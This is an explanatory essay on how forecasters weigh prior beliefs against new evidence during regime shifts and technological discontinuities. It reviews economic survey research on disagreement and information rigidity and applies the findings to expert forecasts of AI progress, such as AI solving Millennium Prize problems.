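# Do forecasters fall back on prior beliefs when technology changes abruptly? The evidence and its meaning for AI

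## What it means to fall back on a prior

Forecasters of economic growth, epidemics or artificial intelligence (AI) usually start with a belief about how things tend to go, often a long-run average or a trend, and revise it as news comes in. Statisticians call the starting belief a prior and each new piece of evidence a signal. Every signal contains some noise. For example, the statistics office will later revise its growth figure, and a benchmark score depends partly on luck. How much weight a forecaster gives to the prior and the signal matters little in quiet times, when both imply similar forecasts, but it can matter a lot after an abrupt change, when they may imply very different ones.

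Economists use the term "regime shift" for a lasting change in the process that generates the data. Old relationships, such as the one between unemployment and inflation, stop holding. A technological discontinuity is a change in a technology's performance or kind that goes far beyond what its earlier trend implied. Both are hard to recognise when they happen, because a forecaster who sees one surprising number has to guess whether it reflects a lasting change or is a fluke.

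A government that relies on expert forecasts of AI will act late if the experts cling to their priors after a real jump, and it will react to noise if they revise their forecasts with every headline. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes LEAP, a monthly survey that collects precise forecasts from 339 specialists of the kind policymakers consult. In August and September 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs LEAP, asked how likely AI was to solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven famous mathematics problems that the Clay Mathematics Institute singled out in 2000. The median expert gave a 10% chance by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040 (Forecasting Research Institute, *Wave 2*, 2025).

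OpenAI released a solution to one of the seven, the Navier–Stokes problem, in September 2026. On November 20, Levent Alpöge of the AI company Anthropic announced a proof of another, the Riemann hypothesis, which he had found with the company's model Claude (Williams 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*). Independent mathematicians confirmed it by computer the next day. Forecasts on the public site Metaculus had pointed to a proof in the 2040s as of July, and in about 2035 shortly before the announcement (Mowshowitz 2026, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*). Within a week of the announcement, traders on a prediction market raised the odds that someone would settle P versus NP, also one of the seven, before 2028 from 5% to more than 50%. Mowshowitz calls that an overreaction but says 5% was too low.

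This example is limited evidence. The Clay institute waits at least two years after publication before it recognises a solution, so the panelists who gave 2027 almost no chance will probably be right as the question was worded. Even if their forecast counts as a large miss, one miss is a poor sample. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* covers five benchmarks related to AI research and development, and the median forecast was mostly on target for them.

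### The weighting rule

The simplest way to describe a forecaster's choice is as a weighted average:

forecast = w × prior + (1 − w) × signal

Here w is the weight on the prior, a number from 0 to 1. A forecaster with w = 1 ignores the news, and one with w = 0 relies on it entirely.

The best w depends on how far each ingredient tends to stray from the truth. The usual measure is variance, the average squared error. If the errors in the prior and the signal are unrelated, the combined forecast has an expected squared error of w² × (prior variance) + (1 − w)² × (noise variance). That sum is smallest when w × (prior variance) equals (1 − w) × (noise variance), which gives

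w = noise variance / (noise variance + prior variance)

A forecaster should therefore rely more on the prior when the signal is noisier, and less when the prior itself is more uncertain. *What Are Uncertainty Shocks?* (Kozeniauskas, Orlik and Veldkamp, 2017) derives the same weights from Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief from evidence, in a model of firms that must forecast how fast productivity will grow.

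Suppose a forecaster wants to predict the length of the longest task an AI system will be able to finish next year. The past trend implies 4 hours, but a new test result points to 6.

| Situation | Prior variance | Noise variance | Best w | Forecast (hours) | Variance that remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the break | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 5.0 | 0.5 |
| The break makes the prior less reliable | 4 | 1 | 0.2 | 5.6 | 0.8 |
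| The break makes the signal noisier | 1 | 4 | 0.8 | 4.4 | 0.8 |
| The break does both | 4 | 4 | 0.5 | 5.0 | 2.0 |

The word "break" fits each of the last three rows, but each calls for a different response. How much weight a forecaster should give new evidence depends only on the ratio of the two variances. When both rise fourfold, the forecaster should be far less sure than before but weigh the evidence exactly as before. In the two middle rows the forecaster is equally unsure, with a variance of 0.8, but should mostly follow the news in one and mostly discount it in the other. An observer who learns only that experts have become less certain therefore cannot tell how the weight they give new evidence should have changed.

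A forecaster who mistakes one case for the other, and gives a prior a weight of 0.8 when it should get 0.2, has an expected squared error of 2.6 instead of 0.8.

A real break can plausibly make a prior less reliable, because the past that produced it no longer resembles the present, or make a signal noisier, because the evidence is of a new kind with no track record. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky observes, in a passage Mowshowitz quotes, that before the Riemann proof one could reasonably ask whether AI was solving famous problems that happened to be easy for it. Each earlier success was then a noisy signal of general mathematical ability.

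Dan Mayland faced the same difficulty with a different kind of evidence. Mayland is a superforecaster, a person picked for accurate forecasts in past tournaments, and he explains his Millennium Prize forecast in the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*. By his rough count, the problems had stood for about a century on average, and mathematicians had solved one. He weighed that discouraging history against an early 2025 remark by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, that his company might be a year and a half from a solution. Mayland considered whether the remark was hype, decided it deserved a good deal of weight, and gave 40% for 2030, about twice the panel's median.

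The rule assumes that the forecaster knows both variances, but nobody knows them during a break. The rule therefore can't be used to determine, in general, whether forecasters should keep or abandon their priors, and finding out what they actually do requires evidence. In *Why do forecasters disagree?*, Patton and Timmermann (2010) fitted a rule of the same form to surveys of professional economists. They replaced the prior's variance with a quantity estimated from the forecasts themselves. This quantity measures how loosely the economists held their priors, which may differ from how loosely they should have held them.

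### Disagreement and uncertainty

Disagreement is the spread of forecasts across people who answer the same question at the same time. Uncertainty is how unsure one forecaster is. Commentators often use disagreement to measure uncertainty, but it can be a poor measure.

*Uncertain and Asymmetric Forecasts* (2024), following work by Zarnowitz and Lambros from 1987, sets out how forecasters' individual uncertainty relates to the disagreement between them. If we pool every forecaster's probability distribution into one, the variance of the pool equals the average individual variance plus the variance of the individual means. For example, if two forecasters expect some capability in 2028 and 2032, each with a variance of 1, the pooled variance is 1 + 4 = 5. If two others expect it in 2029 and 2031, each with a variance of 4, their pooled variance is 4 + 1 = 5. The totals are equal even though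 the first pair are individually more confident and disagree more. In LEAP's early waves, Murphy and colleagues attribute 49% of the total variation to uncertainty within forecasters and 51% to disagreement between them.

Disagreement among forecasters and each forecaster's own uncertainty can move separately. *Tolerable Inflation, Intolerable Uncertainty* (2026) finds that when inflation is below target, surveyed inflation forecasters disagree more, but each stays as confident as before. The two can also move in opposite directions. *Agreed and Disagreed Uncertainty* (2023) reports a strong negative correlation between them in survey data.

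In the model of Kozeniauskas and colleagues, everyone shares a prior, and people differ only in the private signals they receive. If those signals become noisier, people are less certain and give them less weight. Their forecasts move back toward the common prior, so disagreement falls even though uncertainty has risen. If instead the economy itself becomes more volatile, the shared past is a less reliable guide, so people rely more on their private signals, and both disagreement and uncertainty rise.

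That result depends on forecasters sharing a prior. The economists whom Patton and Timmermann studied differ in their long-run beliefs, so putting more weight on their priors pushes their forecasts apart. Whether disagreement widens after a shock is therefore a separate question from whether forecasters put more weight on their priors.

### Three behaviours with one name

"Falling back on priors" can describe a forecaster who considers the news and gives the prior more weight. Some of the LEAP panelists who gave low odds on the Millennium Prize question reasoned much like this. They knew about AI's gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad but thought them a weak guide to problems that can take a whole career. Many relied on the base rate, or how often such events have happened in the past, which was one problem solved out of seven in 25 years. Panelists with high forecasts mostly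 did not discuss base rates, or argued that AI had changed the situation. Both positions are judgments about w, and either can be correct.

A forecaster may also not update at all. Mowshowitz points out that many people on Metaculus do not keep their forecasts up to date, so the 2035 date probably lagged what active forecasters believed. A few inactive forecasters make little difference, but a large share can make the whole panel look sceptical of new evidence. If 60 of 100 forecasters with the same prior never revisit their answers, and the other 40 respond strongly to a signal, with a w of 0.2, the mean forecast moves as if everyone had a w of 0.68, and the median does not move at all.

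Asking the same people again helps distinguish inattention from doubt. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) suggests that repeated panels such as LEAP may separate updating from noise, though it warns that expert surveys also suffer from anchoring, the pull of a number already in mind. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), 74% of participants stayed within one point of their earlier forecast when the panel returned after nine months to a question about AI's impact by 2040. These participants had at least looked at the question again, but the figure doesn't show whether they discounted the intervening news or found little in it to change their minds.

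In the remaining behaviour, forecasters trust the news but expect its effect to fade over a long horizon, the time between making a forecast and the event it concerns. If 95% of any departure from average growth survives from one month to the next, 54% is left after a year (0.95 to the power 12) and 29% after two years. Even a forecaster who believes today's signal completely will therefore predict something close to the long-run average two years out. Patton and Timmermann work with a similar rate of fading and find that economists' forecasts of American growth differ far more at 24 months than at one month, because each forecaster returns to a different long-run average. If everyone shared the same average, old information would make their forecasts converge instead. *Information Divergence and Endogenous Evolution of Asymmetric Information* (2026) describes this as a "stale consensus",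 in which each forecaster's uncertainty grows while the forecasts converge.

Comparing forecasts at different horizons helps identify this behaviour. If a panel's forecast for next quarter jumps but its forecast for two years ahead barely changes, its members have probably absorbed the news and expect the effect to fade. If neither forecast changes, they have discounted the news or missed it. Expecting a shock to fade is sound when the old average still holds, but after a regime shift, forecasters who expect this are predicting a return to an average that no longer applies.

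Researchers have taken four positions on how forecasters respond, or should respond, to abrupt change. Patton and Timmermann found that economists disagree more in recessions and concluded that they appear to rely more on their priors in bad times. Others argue that a large shock draws forecasters' attention and makes them update faster than they do in calm periods. A third group holds that disagreement can grow without any change in the weight on the prior, because people interpret the same news differently. A fourth group advises forecasters to keep to the base rate, arguing that this will usually be right because most apparent breaks turn out smaller than they first look.

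## The case that forecasters lean harder on prior beliefs in downturns

The claim that forecasters rely more on their priors in bad times comes mainly from Patton and Timmermann. They present strong evidence that professional economists hold different long-run beliefs. Their evidence that economists rely more on those beliefs in recessions is much weaker, because it comes from a single estimate, for economic growth only.

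### Why economists disagree two years ahead

Consensus Economics, a survey firm, asks private-sector economists every month for forecasts for the current and next calendar years. Patton and Timmermann used its forecasts of American growth and inflation for each year from 1991 to 2008. Each target year has 24 monthly rounds, from two years to one month before the year ends. Each round included 15 to 33 economists, 26 on average. The table shows the average standard deviation of their forecasts, in percentage points.

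| Months before the end of the year | Disagreement about growth | Disagreement about inflation |
|---|---|---|
| 24 | 0.42 | 0.44 |
| 12 | 0.38 | 0.32 |
| 6 | 0.20 | 0.18 |
| 3 | 0.13 | 0.11 |
| 1 | 0.07 | 0.08 |

In the survey, economists' disagreement levels off at about 0.4 points as the horizon lengthens, which suggests that they expect different long-run averages. If they differed only in the data they see, their disagreement would shrink towards zero.

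The fall from 0.42 to 0.07 means less than it seems to, because most of the year's growth has already happened by late November and economists have little left to disagree about. *Fundamental disagreement*, in the version that Andrade, Crump and colleagues published in 2016, reports the opposite pattern for growth, with more disagreement at short horizons than at long ones. The use of calendar-year forecasts probably explains part of this difference. The 0.42 is more informative, and both papers find that forecasters disagree about the long run. Two years is probably long enough to count as the long run, since Patton and Timmermann cite a finding by Lahiri and Sheng, in *Learning and heterogeneity in GDP and inflation forecasts* (2010), that 24-month and ten-year forecasts are very similar.

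Economists who are optimistic one year also tend to be optimistic the next. Patton and Timmermann sorted the economists into thirds each year by how high their forecasts were. If their forecasts differed only because of luck or short-lived information, an economist in the top third would have a one-in-three chance of being there again the next year. For forecasts more than a year ahead, the actual chance was 66% for growth and 70% for inflation. Economists in the bottom third stayed there 58% of the time for growth and 60% for inflation, and only 7% of those in the top third for growth dropped to the bottom third. The forecasts did not converge over eighteen years, even though the economists had data in common, and those with long records in the survey disagreed about as much as newcomers.

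Patton and Timmermann attribute these lasting differences to "priors or models" and cannot tell which. The economist Robin Hanson calls that wording sloppy in *Disagreement Is Far*, on Overcoming Bias. Patton and Timmermann raise the possibility that economists may calculate their averages over different periods because they date structural breaks differently. An economist who thinks the economy changed in 1984 might ignore earlier data, while a colleague uses the whole post-war record. Their forecasts would then differ because they disagree about whether, and when, a regime shift took place.

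Noisy information could also explain why forecasters disagree about the long run. Eusepi, Crump and colleagues (2014), in *Noisy Information and Fundamental Disagreement*, reproduce this disagreement in a model where all forecasters start with the same prior and receive equally precise signals. Forecasters update their beliefs about the long run as information comes in, and those beliefs differ because each forecaster sees different noise. The persistent optimists are harder to explain this way, since differences due to noise alone should eventually fade.

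### A pull towards a personal average

In the model of Patton and Timmermann, each economist has a personal long-run average for growth and mixes it with a forecast from current data:

forecast = w × personal average + (1 − w) × data-based forecast

w = error variance of the data-based forecast / (κ² + error variance of the data-based forecast)

This is the weighting rule described earlier, where a higher κ² means economists hold less firmly to their averages. Each month, every economist sees a growth figure that contains some noise common to all of them and some unique to that economist. The data-based forecast comes from a Kalman filter, a standard method for updating an estimate as each noisy figure arrives.

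The data-based forecast becomes more accurate as the year goes on, so w falls even if κ² doesn't change. For inflation, the personal average has a weight of 5% in the fitted model three months before the end of the year and 0.9% one month before. Lahiri and Sheng also note that anchoring, where long-run forecasts stay close to initial beliefs, follows from Bayes' rule. So a two-year forecast that stays close to the prior in a recession may not be unusual.

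To estimate the model, Patton and Timmermann simulated 50 years of forecasts by 30 artificial economists. They adjusted the parameters until the simulated disagreement and consensus forecast errors matched the survey at six horizons. The growth model fits well, and its best version has personal averages with a standard deviation of 0.38 points and no private noise. Removing the differences in personal averages made the fit poor at every horizon but the shortest, while removing private noise made almost no difference.

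However, private information can have only a small effect in the model, which assumes that everyone can work out last month's figure free of private noise because earlier survey results are public. A private signal is therefore useful for only about a month. The estimate of zero private noise also has a standard error of 2.3, about 15 times the next largest in the growth model. The model can explain the survey without private noise, but the estimate does not rule it out.

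A statistical test rejects the model for inflation. One month before the end of the year, the spread of inflation forecasts is almost as large as the consensus forecast's typical error of 0.08 points. For growth, the typical error is 0.30 points, about four times the spread. Economists who give 99% of the weight to nearly identical data-based forecasts should disagree very little, and Patton and Timmermann call the excess disagreement about inflation a puzzle.

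### What changes when the economy weakens

In the model, if everyone has the same data-based forecast, disagreement equals w times the spread of the personal averages. Suppose two economists have long-run averages of 2% and 4%, and the latest data point to growth of 1%. If w is 0.2, they forecast 1.2% and 1.6%. If w is 0.6, they forecast 1.6% and 2.8%. The gap triples from 0.4 to 1.2 points, although their long-run averages and the data are unchanged.

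Patton and Timmermann tracked the state of the economy with the default spread, the extra yield on medium-grade corporate bonds compared with the safest ones, which widens in downturns. In their sample it ranged from 0.55 percentage points in calm years to 3.38 in December 2008. They regressed the logarithm of disagreement, measured as a variance, on the logarithm of the spread. The estimated elasticity was 0.43 for growth and 0.78 for inflation, both several times their standard errors.

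When the default spread doubles, the standard deviation of growth forecasts rises by about 16% and that of inflation forecasts by about 31%. At those rates, disagreement about growth would rise by roughly half between the calmest and most stressed months in the sample, and disagreement about inflation would double. The sample contains at most three American recessions, so the 432 monthly observations provide less independent evidence than their number suggests. Still, the survey data show fairly clearly that disagreement widens in bad times.

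Whether forecasters put more weight on priors in downturns is much less certain. Patton and Timmermann let κ² vary with the default spread. For growth forecasts, they estimate an elasticity of −4.45, with a standard error of 2.28. The negative sign means that economists rely more on their personal averages when the spread is wide. This direction is plausible, as the estimate is significant at the 10% level but just misses the 5% level. The size of the effect is close to unknown. The estimate implies that doubling the spread divides κ² by about 22, but the 90% confidence interval runs from a factor of less than 2 to one of nearly 300.

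The same elasticity for inflation is positive, at 1.19, with a standard error of 4.56, and the test again rejects the model. Disagreement is more strongly linked to the default spread for inflation than for growth, yet the inflation estimate provides no evidence that economists leaned harder on their priors in bad times.

The growth result also depends on what Patton and Timmermann held fixed. They let κ² vary with the business cycle but kept the amount of private noise constant because private noise explained little of the average disagreement. It could still matter a lot in a recession. They also held the spread of personal averages fixed. Disagreement in the model is roughly the product of that spread and w, so it could have risen because economists became more divided about long-run growth, with no change in how tightly they held their views.

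In the model, a wider spread of personal averages mainly increases disagreement at long horizons, whereas a lower κ² mainly increases it at short ones, where w starts out small. The survey shows more disagreement about growth in years when the consensus forecast is low, and all 14 of the statistically significant correlations are at horizons of 15 months or less. That pattern fits a heavier weight on priors better than a wider spread of personal averages. This evidence is weak, though, because the consensus forecast barely moves at the longest horizons and so is a poor indicator there of whether a recession is coming.

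Even if w rises, economists may be right to raise it. The model assumes that the economy is equally volatile in good and bad times. If the data become harder to interpret in a recession, the best w goes up, and this would appear in the estimates as a fall in κ². Patton and Timmermann cite a theory by Van Nieuwerburgh and Veldkamp that could explain such a change. In it, economic activity produces information, so forecasters get fewer signals in a slump.

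Evidence from the 2008 financial crisis suggests that inflation forecasters leaned less on their prior beliefs during that downturn. Giacomini, Skreta and Turen studied how experts updated their inflation forecasts between 2007 and 2014. The forecasters could revise at any time and could see one another's numbers. *Heterogeneity, Inattention, and Bayesian Updates* (2020) finds that differing priors and inattention are enough to explain lasting disagreement in normal times, but not during the crisis. The earlier version, *Models, Inattention and Bayesian Updates* (2018), reports that forecasters normally have high faith in their own models and lose it in a crisis.

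The two sets of results conflict less than they appear to, because Giacomini and colleagues studied inflation, and Patton and Timmermann also found no shift towards priors in inflation forecasts. Forecasters may still lean harder on priors in downturns when they forecast growth, but evidence that forecasts incorporate news faster in recessions counts against this.

In their 2014 working paper, *Fundamental disagreement*, Andrade, Crump and colleagues acknowledge that models in which everyone shares a prior fall short in explaining why disagreement at medium and long horizons varies over time. The version that Andrade and colleagues published two years later uses a more general model, which they report can also explain this variation.

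### Long-run inflation forecasts that stay wrong for years

If forecasters cling to old beliefs, their errors should persist. Fisher, Melosi and Rast (2025), in *Long-Run Inflation Expectations*, find persistent errors among 51 regular participants in the US Survey of Professional Forecasters between 1991 and 2023. They compared the panel's long-run inflation forecasts with an estimate of trend inflation, the part of inflation that does not fade. In the early 1990s the average forecast lagged behind a falling trend. The two were close from 1999 to 2008, at about 2.5%. The trend then fell to 1.7% by 2015, while the average forecast moved much more slowly.

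Fisher and colleagues attribute most of this to forecasters mistaking lasting noise for a real change in the trend, although it looks like reliance on a prior. In their model, forecasters learn about the trend from inflation itself, private judgement and a signal that reaches everyone, such as central bank statements or widely read news. About 96% of the noise in the shared signal carries over from one quarter to the next. All but one of the forecasters behave as if it faded faster. When the signal stays high for several years, they conclude that the trend must have risen and raise their forecasts, so their errors persist.

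The same forecasters overreact to news. Fisher and colleagues regressed each forecast error (the trend minus the forecast) on the forecaster's latest revision. The coefficient would be about zero if forecasters used information well and positive if they revised too little. The estimate was −0.48, with a standard error of 0.03, so roughly half of a typical revision was excessive. For inflation forecasts less than a year ahead, the coefficient was small and statistically insignificant. The panel's long-run forecasts can therefore be wrong for years even though its members overreact to each piece of news, and an observer who sees only the lasting errors could mistake them for stubbornness.

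One result in the paper does resemble a retreat to priors in a downturn. From the late 1990s until shortly before the Great Recession of 2007–09, the median forecaster changed their forecast by about 0.16 percentage points when the shared signal moved by 0.25 points. This response fell sharply at the start of the recession, and disagreement among forecasters grew considerably while interest rates were near zero, from late 2008 to 2015. Fisher and colleagues estimate that the shared signal became noisier in those years, so a weaker response was reasonable.

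They attribute the change to interest rates rather than to the recession. A central bank whose policy rate is near zero can no longer cut it to show how serious it is about its inflation target. The timing supports this explanation. The median response was stable through the 2001 recession, when rates stayed above zero. It fell again when rates returned to near zero in 2020, and rose after the central bank raised rates at the end of each near-zero period. A weaker response to shared news also doesn't prove that forecasters gave more weight to their priors, since they may have relied more on private judgement.

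### Professionals and consumers when inflation changes course

A lasting change in inflation is a harder test than a recession, because the old average stops being a good guide. *Trust the Experts?* (Goodspeed, 2022) compares two long-running American surveys, one of professional economists and one of consumers. Since 1960 the professionals have been slightly more accurate, missing inflation over a year by an average of 1.42 percentage points, compared with 1.56 for consumers. Their lead comes from periods of low and stable inflation. Between 1966 and 1980, as inflation climbed, the professionals missed by 2.42 points on average and the consumers by 1.99.

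Goodspeed also identified regime changes directly. A month counts as an upward shift if both current inflation and average inflation over the next five years are at least two standard deviations above the average for the previous five years. Downward shifts are defined in the opposite way. The table gives the average forecast error in percentage points. Positive errors mean inflation was higher than forecast.

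| Period | Consumers | Professionals |
|---|---|---|
| No change of regime | −0.69 | 0.25 |
| Shift to high inflation | 0.80 | 2.38 |
| Shift to lower inflation | −1.41 | −1.29 |

Professionals badly underestimated inflation when it shifted upwards, as one would expect of people who rely on a calmer past. Consumers made smaller errors, but much of their advantage comes from a habit of giving higher numbers. When the regime is stable, their forecasts average 0.94 points higher than the professionals'. During upward shifts the gap between the two groups' errors is 1.58 points, so only 0.64 points of it are specific to the shift. Professionals also raised their average forecast almost as much as consumers did between the early 1960s and 1966–1980, by 3.92 points compared with 4.12.

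When inflation shifts downwards, the consumers' advantage disappears. Goodspeed describes consumers as more accurate in both directions, but the two groups' average errors in disinflations differ only slightly, and the difference is not statistically significant.

Differences among the professionals also look more like fixed leanings than differences in skill at spotting change. From 1966 to 1980, while inflation was rising, economists at labour organisations had the smallest average error, underestimating inflation by 1.94 points. They then overestimated it by 2.34 points during the disinflation of 1980–87, more than academic, government or bank economists did. Federal Reserve economists had the largest average error of any group in the earlier period and one of the smallest in the later one. A group that habitually forecasts high inflation will do well when inflation rises and badly when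 it falls, much like the persistent optimists and pessimists in the growth survey.

The definition of a regime shift also relies on the next five years of inflation, which no forecaster could see, so it selects periods when the past turned out to be misleading. Even a forecaster who gave the old average its proper weight would make large errors in those periods. The comparison with consumers is useful because both groups faced the same surprises, but it can't show how much weight the professionals should have put on their priors.

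Goodspeed offers two explanations for why professionals forecast poorly when inflation shifts upward. They may update slowly because they trust formal models based on the past, which can fail when the process behind inflation changes. Consumers, meanwhile, may watch prices more closely once inflation starts to cost them money. They tend to be more accurate than professionals when inflation passes about 3.5%, and they were again in 2021–22. If attention explains the difference, a large enough shock could make forecasters update faster.

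## The case that large shocks make forecasters update faster

A forecaster who skips a few months of news loses little accuracy in a calm economy but can make a large error in a volatile one. A big shock therefore gives forecasters a reason to look at the data more often and more closely. Most of the evidence suggests that they do drop their old forecasts faster after obvious shocks, but there is much less evidence about shocks that change how the economy works.

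### How to measure the weight on old forecasts

The standard test comes from Coibion and Gorodnichenko (2010), in *Information Rigidity and the Expectations Formation Process*, a working paper whose final version appeared in 2015. They start from a panel whose new consensus mixes its old one with the forecast that the latest news justifies:

new consensus = w × old consensus + (1 − w) × fully informed forecast

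If w is above zero, the consensus moves only part of the way, and the rest of the adjustment shows up later as a forecast error. Suppose the consensus for growth was 2% and the news justifies 4%. With a w of 0.5, the consensus rises by 1 point to 3% and will on average prove 1 point too low. With a w of 0.25, it rises by 1.5 points and will prove 0.5 points too low. The expected error is w / (1 − w) times the revision, which researchers can estimate from past forecasts:

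outcome − consensus = constant + b × latest revision of the consensus + unpredictable error

The weight on old beliefs is then b / (1 + b). A b of zero means the panel absorbs news at once, and a b of 1 means it moves halfway. A negative b means it revises too far, and the formula no longer gives a meaningful weight.

Economists call slow absorption of news "information rigidity". The regression cannot identify its cause, since b is 1 whether every forecaster updates halfway because the news is noisy or half of them update fully while the rest haven't looked at the news.

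For American inflation forecasts from 1969 to 2010, Coibion and Gorodnichenko estimate a b of 1.23, with a standard error of 0.50, which implies a weight of 0.55 on old beliefs. If inattention were the whole explanation, the average forecaster would update every six to seven months. Forecasters absorb other news faster. The estimate of b is 0.65 across thirteen American economic variables and 0.69 across five variables in twelve rich countries. Both imply a weight of about 0.4 on old beliefs.

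Professionals might also see the news but revise slowly on purpose, because clients dislike forecasters who keep changing their forecasts. Coibion and Gorodnichenko doubt that this explains much. They also find a positive b for consumers, who answer surveys anonymously, and for inflation forecasts inferred from market prices, where reacting slowly costs money, though the market estimate is imprecise.

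A positive b for the panel's average forecast may not hold for individual forecasters. Each forecaster can overreact to their own information while the consensus moves too slowly, because individual noise largely cancels out in the average. This helps explain why Fisher and colleagues found a negative coefficient in a similar regression on individual forecasters' long-run inflation forecasts.

### Recessions and calm decades

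Coibion and Gorodnichenko estimated b separately for each quarter to see whether rigidity changes over time, then traced its average path after the start of each American recession since 1969. On average, b starts high and stays high for several quarters. After one to two years it is statistically indistinguishable from zero. It stays low for about two years, then rises again.

The delay makes the faster updating less useful. Every American recession in those years ended within 18 months, so much of the fast updating came late in the downturn or during the recovery. Forecasters were about as slow as usual in the first few quarters, when revisions would have helped most.

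The fall in b may not reflect greater attention. Angeletos, Huo and Sastry (2020), in *Imperfect Macroeconomic Expectations*, find that forecasts under-react to economy-wide shocks at first and overshoot later. Under-reaction makes b positive and overshooting makes it negative. If a panel responded to every shock this way, its b could start high and fall a year or so later with no change in attention.

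Over longer periods, rigidity falls when the economy is more volatile. It fell through the turbulent 1970s, reached its lowest point in 1983–84, and then rose for more than two decades as American growth became steadier. Coibion and Gorodnichenko suggest that this rise made the economy more vulnerable by 2008, since a shock does more damage when people are slow to notice it.

### After 11 September 2001

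A terrorist attack is much easier to notice than the start of a recession. In August 2001, the consensus forecast was that American output in the first quarter of 2002 would be about 2% higher than a year earlier. In a special Consensus Economics survey that October, the forecast was −0.5%. Coibion and Gorodnichenko estimated how b differed in the three quarters after the September 11 attacks.

| Forecasts | b in other periods | b after the attacks |
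|---|---|---|
| US, five variables, 1968–2010 | 0.41 | −0.48 |
| US, thirteen variables, 1982–2010 | 0.71 | −0.33 |
| Twelve countries, five variables, 1989–2010 | 0.74 | −0.09 |

Across the twelve countries, b after the attacks is statistically indistinguishable from zero, so forecasters seem to have incorporated the news immediately. American forecasters cut their forecasts too far. By February 2002 they had raised their growth forecasts substantially but barely changed those for industrial production.

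Three quarters are a small sample, and the regression compares forecasts with what happened afterwards. If the economy recovered faster than anyone could have predicted in October 2001, reasonable forecasts would look like an overreaction. Estimates of b for single quarters have the same weakness, because one later surprise can affect every forecast in the quarter.

Sheng and Wallen avoid this problem in *Information Rigidity in Macroeconomic Forecasts* by using a measure that doesn't depend on outcomes. They took monthly growth and inflation forecasts for the G7 countries from 1990 to 2012 and counted the share of forecasters who made no meaningful revision in a given month. A revision counted as meaningful if it exceeded 5% of the variable's average size over the previous five years, or roughly 0.1 percentage points. Forecasters may make smaller changes only because clients like to see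 a new number.

On average, forecasters took two to three months to make a meaningful revision. Rigidity rose in calm expansions and fell in recessions and when economic policy was uncertain. It almost vanished in the United States after the 2001 attacks and fell in all seven countries during the Great Recession. It also dropped sharply in Germany in the autumn of 1990, when the country reunified. Reunification changed the German economy permanently, so it is closer to a regime shift than most of the other shocks, but it is only one case.

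This measure can exaggerate how much faster forecasters learn in a crisis. A forecaster who always keeps 90% of the old forecast will revise by 0.05 points when news justifies a change of 0.5, which falls below the threshold, and by 0.3 points when news justifies a change of 3, which counts. The forecaster would seem to have become attentive, although the weight on the old forecast is still 0.9. The regression has a different weakness, which is that luck can distort it, so it is somewhat reassuring that both methods show less rigidity in recessions and after the attacks.

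In *Inflation, Attention and Expectations*, Briand, Marcellino and Stevanovic (2025) also found that professional forecasters' estimated rigidity was lower when attention to inflation was high. They measured attention by Google searches and by the share of *Wall Street Journal* headlines that mention inflation, with data up to early 2024. Both measures tend to be high when inflation is high, and Briand and colleagues take no position on causation. Their result fits Goodspeed's suggestion that attention rises with inflation, but it doesn't prove it.

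### What natural disasters add

*Expectation Formation Following Large, Unexpected Shocks* (Baker, McElroy and Sheng, 2020) studies how forecasters responded to natural disasters in 54 countries. An earthquake has a clear date, and forecasters' beliefs can't cause it, so it is easier to attribute a change in their behaviour to the shock. This is harder with a recession, which builds up over months and has causes that may also affect how people forecast.

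Baker and colleagues find that b falls from 0.555 in ordinary times to about 0.27 after a disaster. This implies that the weight on old beliefs falls from 0.36 to 0.21, so the consensus moves 79% of the way to the fully informed forecast after a disaster, compared with 64% in ordinary times. The change is substantial, but some rigidity remains even after a shock that everyone has heard about.

They also group forecasters by how often each one usually revises. Attentive forecasters already follow the news, so a disaster mainly makes them less certain about what will happen next, and their forecasts tend to move away from the previous consensus. Inattentive forecasters often have outdated forecasts. A disaster prompts many of them to update at once, and their forecasts tend to move towards the consensus.

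Overall disagreement can therefore shrink even as the attentive forecasters grow further apart. Suppose two attentive forecasters expect growth of 1.9% and 2.1%, while two inattentive ones still have old forecasts of 3.0% and 3.4%. After a disaster, the attentive pair move to 0.7% and 1.3%, and the inattentive pair finally update, to 0.9% and 1.1%. The gap between the attentive forecasters has tripled, from 0.2 to 0.6 percentage points, but the range across the whole panel has fallen from 1.5 points to 0.6. Someone who saw only the narrower range might conclude that the outlook had become clearer, even though the best-informed forecasters had become less sure.

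Baker and colleagues acknowledge that disasters of this kind do not change how the economy works, so they are not regime shifts. After a flood, a forecaster has to notice the event and estimate the damage, usually with the same model. After a regime shift, the forecaster also has to recognise that the model no longer fits. Faster updating after disasters is therefore good evidence that large shocks overcome inattention, but weak evidence that they make people abandon a model.

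### Old forecasts and long-run averages

These findings seem to contradict Patton and Timmermann's evidence that economists give more weight to their priors when growth weakens. Both could be right, because they concern different priors. Coibion and Gorodnichenko measure the weight on the panel's last forecast, while Patton and Timmermann estimate the weight on each economist's long-run average.

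Forecasters can abandon last quarter's forecast quickly and still fall back on a long-run average. Suppose an economist forecast growth of 3% last quarter, believes that it averages 2% in the long run, and now sees data that point to −1%. If the economist gives the long-run average a weight of 0.6 and the new data a weight of 0.4, the new forecast is 0.8%. The prior gets most of the weight, yet the forecast falls by 2.2 points. If growth turns out to be about 0.8%, the regression will show no rigidity.

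How readily forecasters revise also depends on the horizon. Coibion and Gorodnichenko mostly study forecasts up to a year ahead, and they expect differences between forecasters' models to matter more at longer horizons. Sheng and Wallen find that forecasters revise most readily 10 to 17 months before the end of the target year. At 18 to 23 months, forecasters tend to stick to their priors and wait for clearer news. They also revise less in the last nine months, when most of the year's data are already in.

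Sheng and Wallen find that forecasts for both the current and the next calendar year become less rigid in recessions. This counts against the idea that forecasters simply hold on to their longer-range forecasts in a downturn. They could still be retreating to long-run averages, since moving a forecast back to an average is also a revision. Experience may matter too, because forecasters with a long record in the survey revise less readily than newcomers. Sheng and Wallen attribute this to more ingrained priors.

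### Did forecasters abandon their models in 2008?

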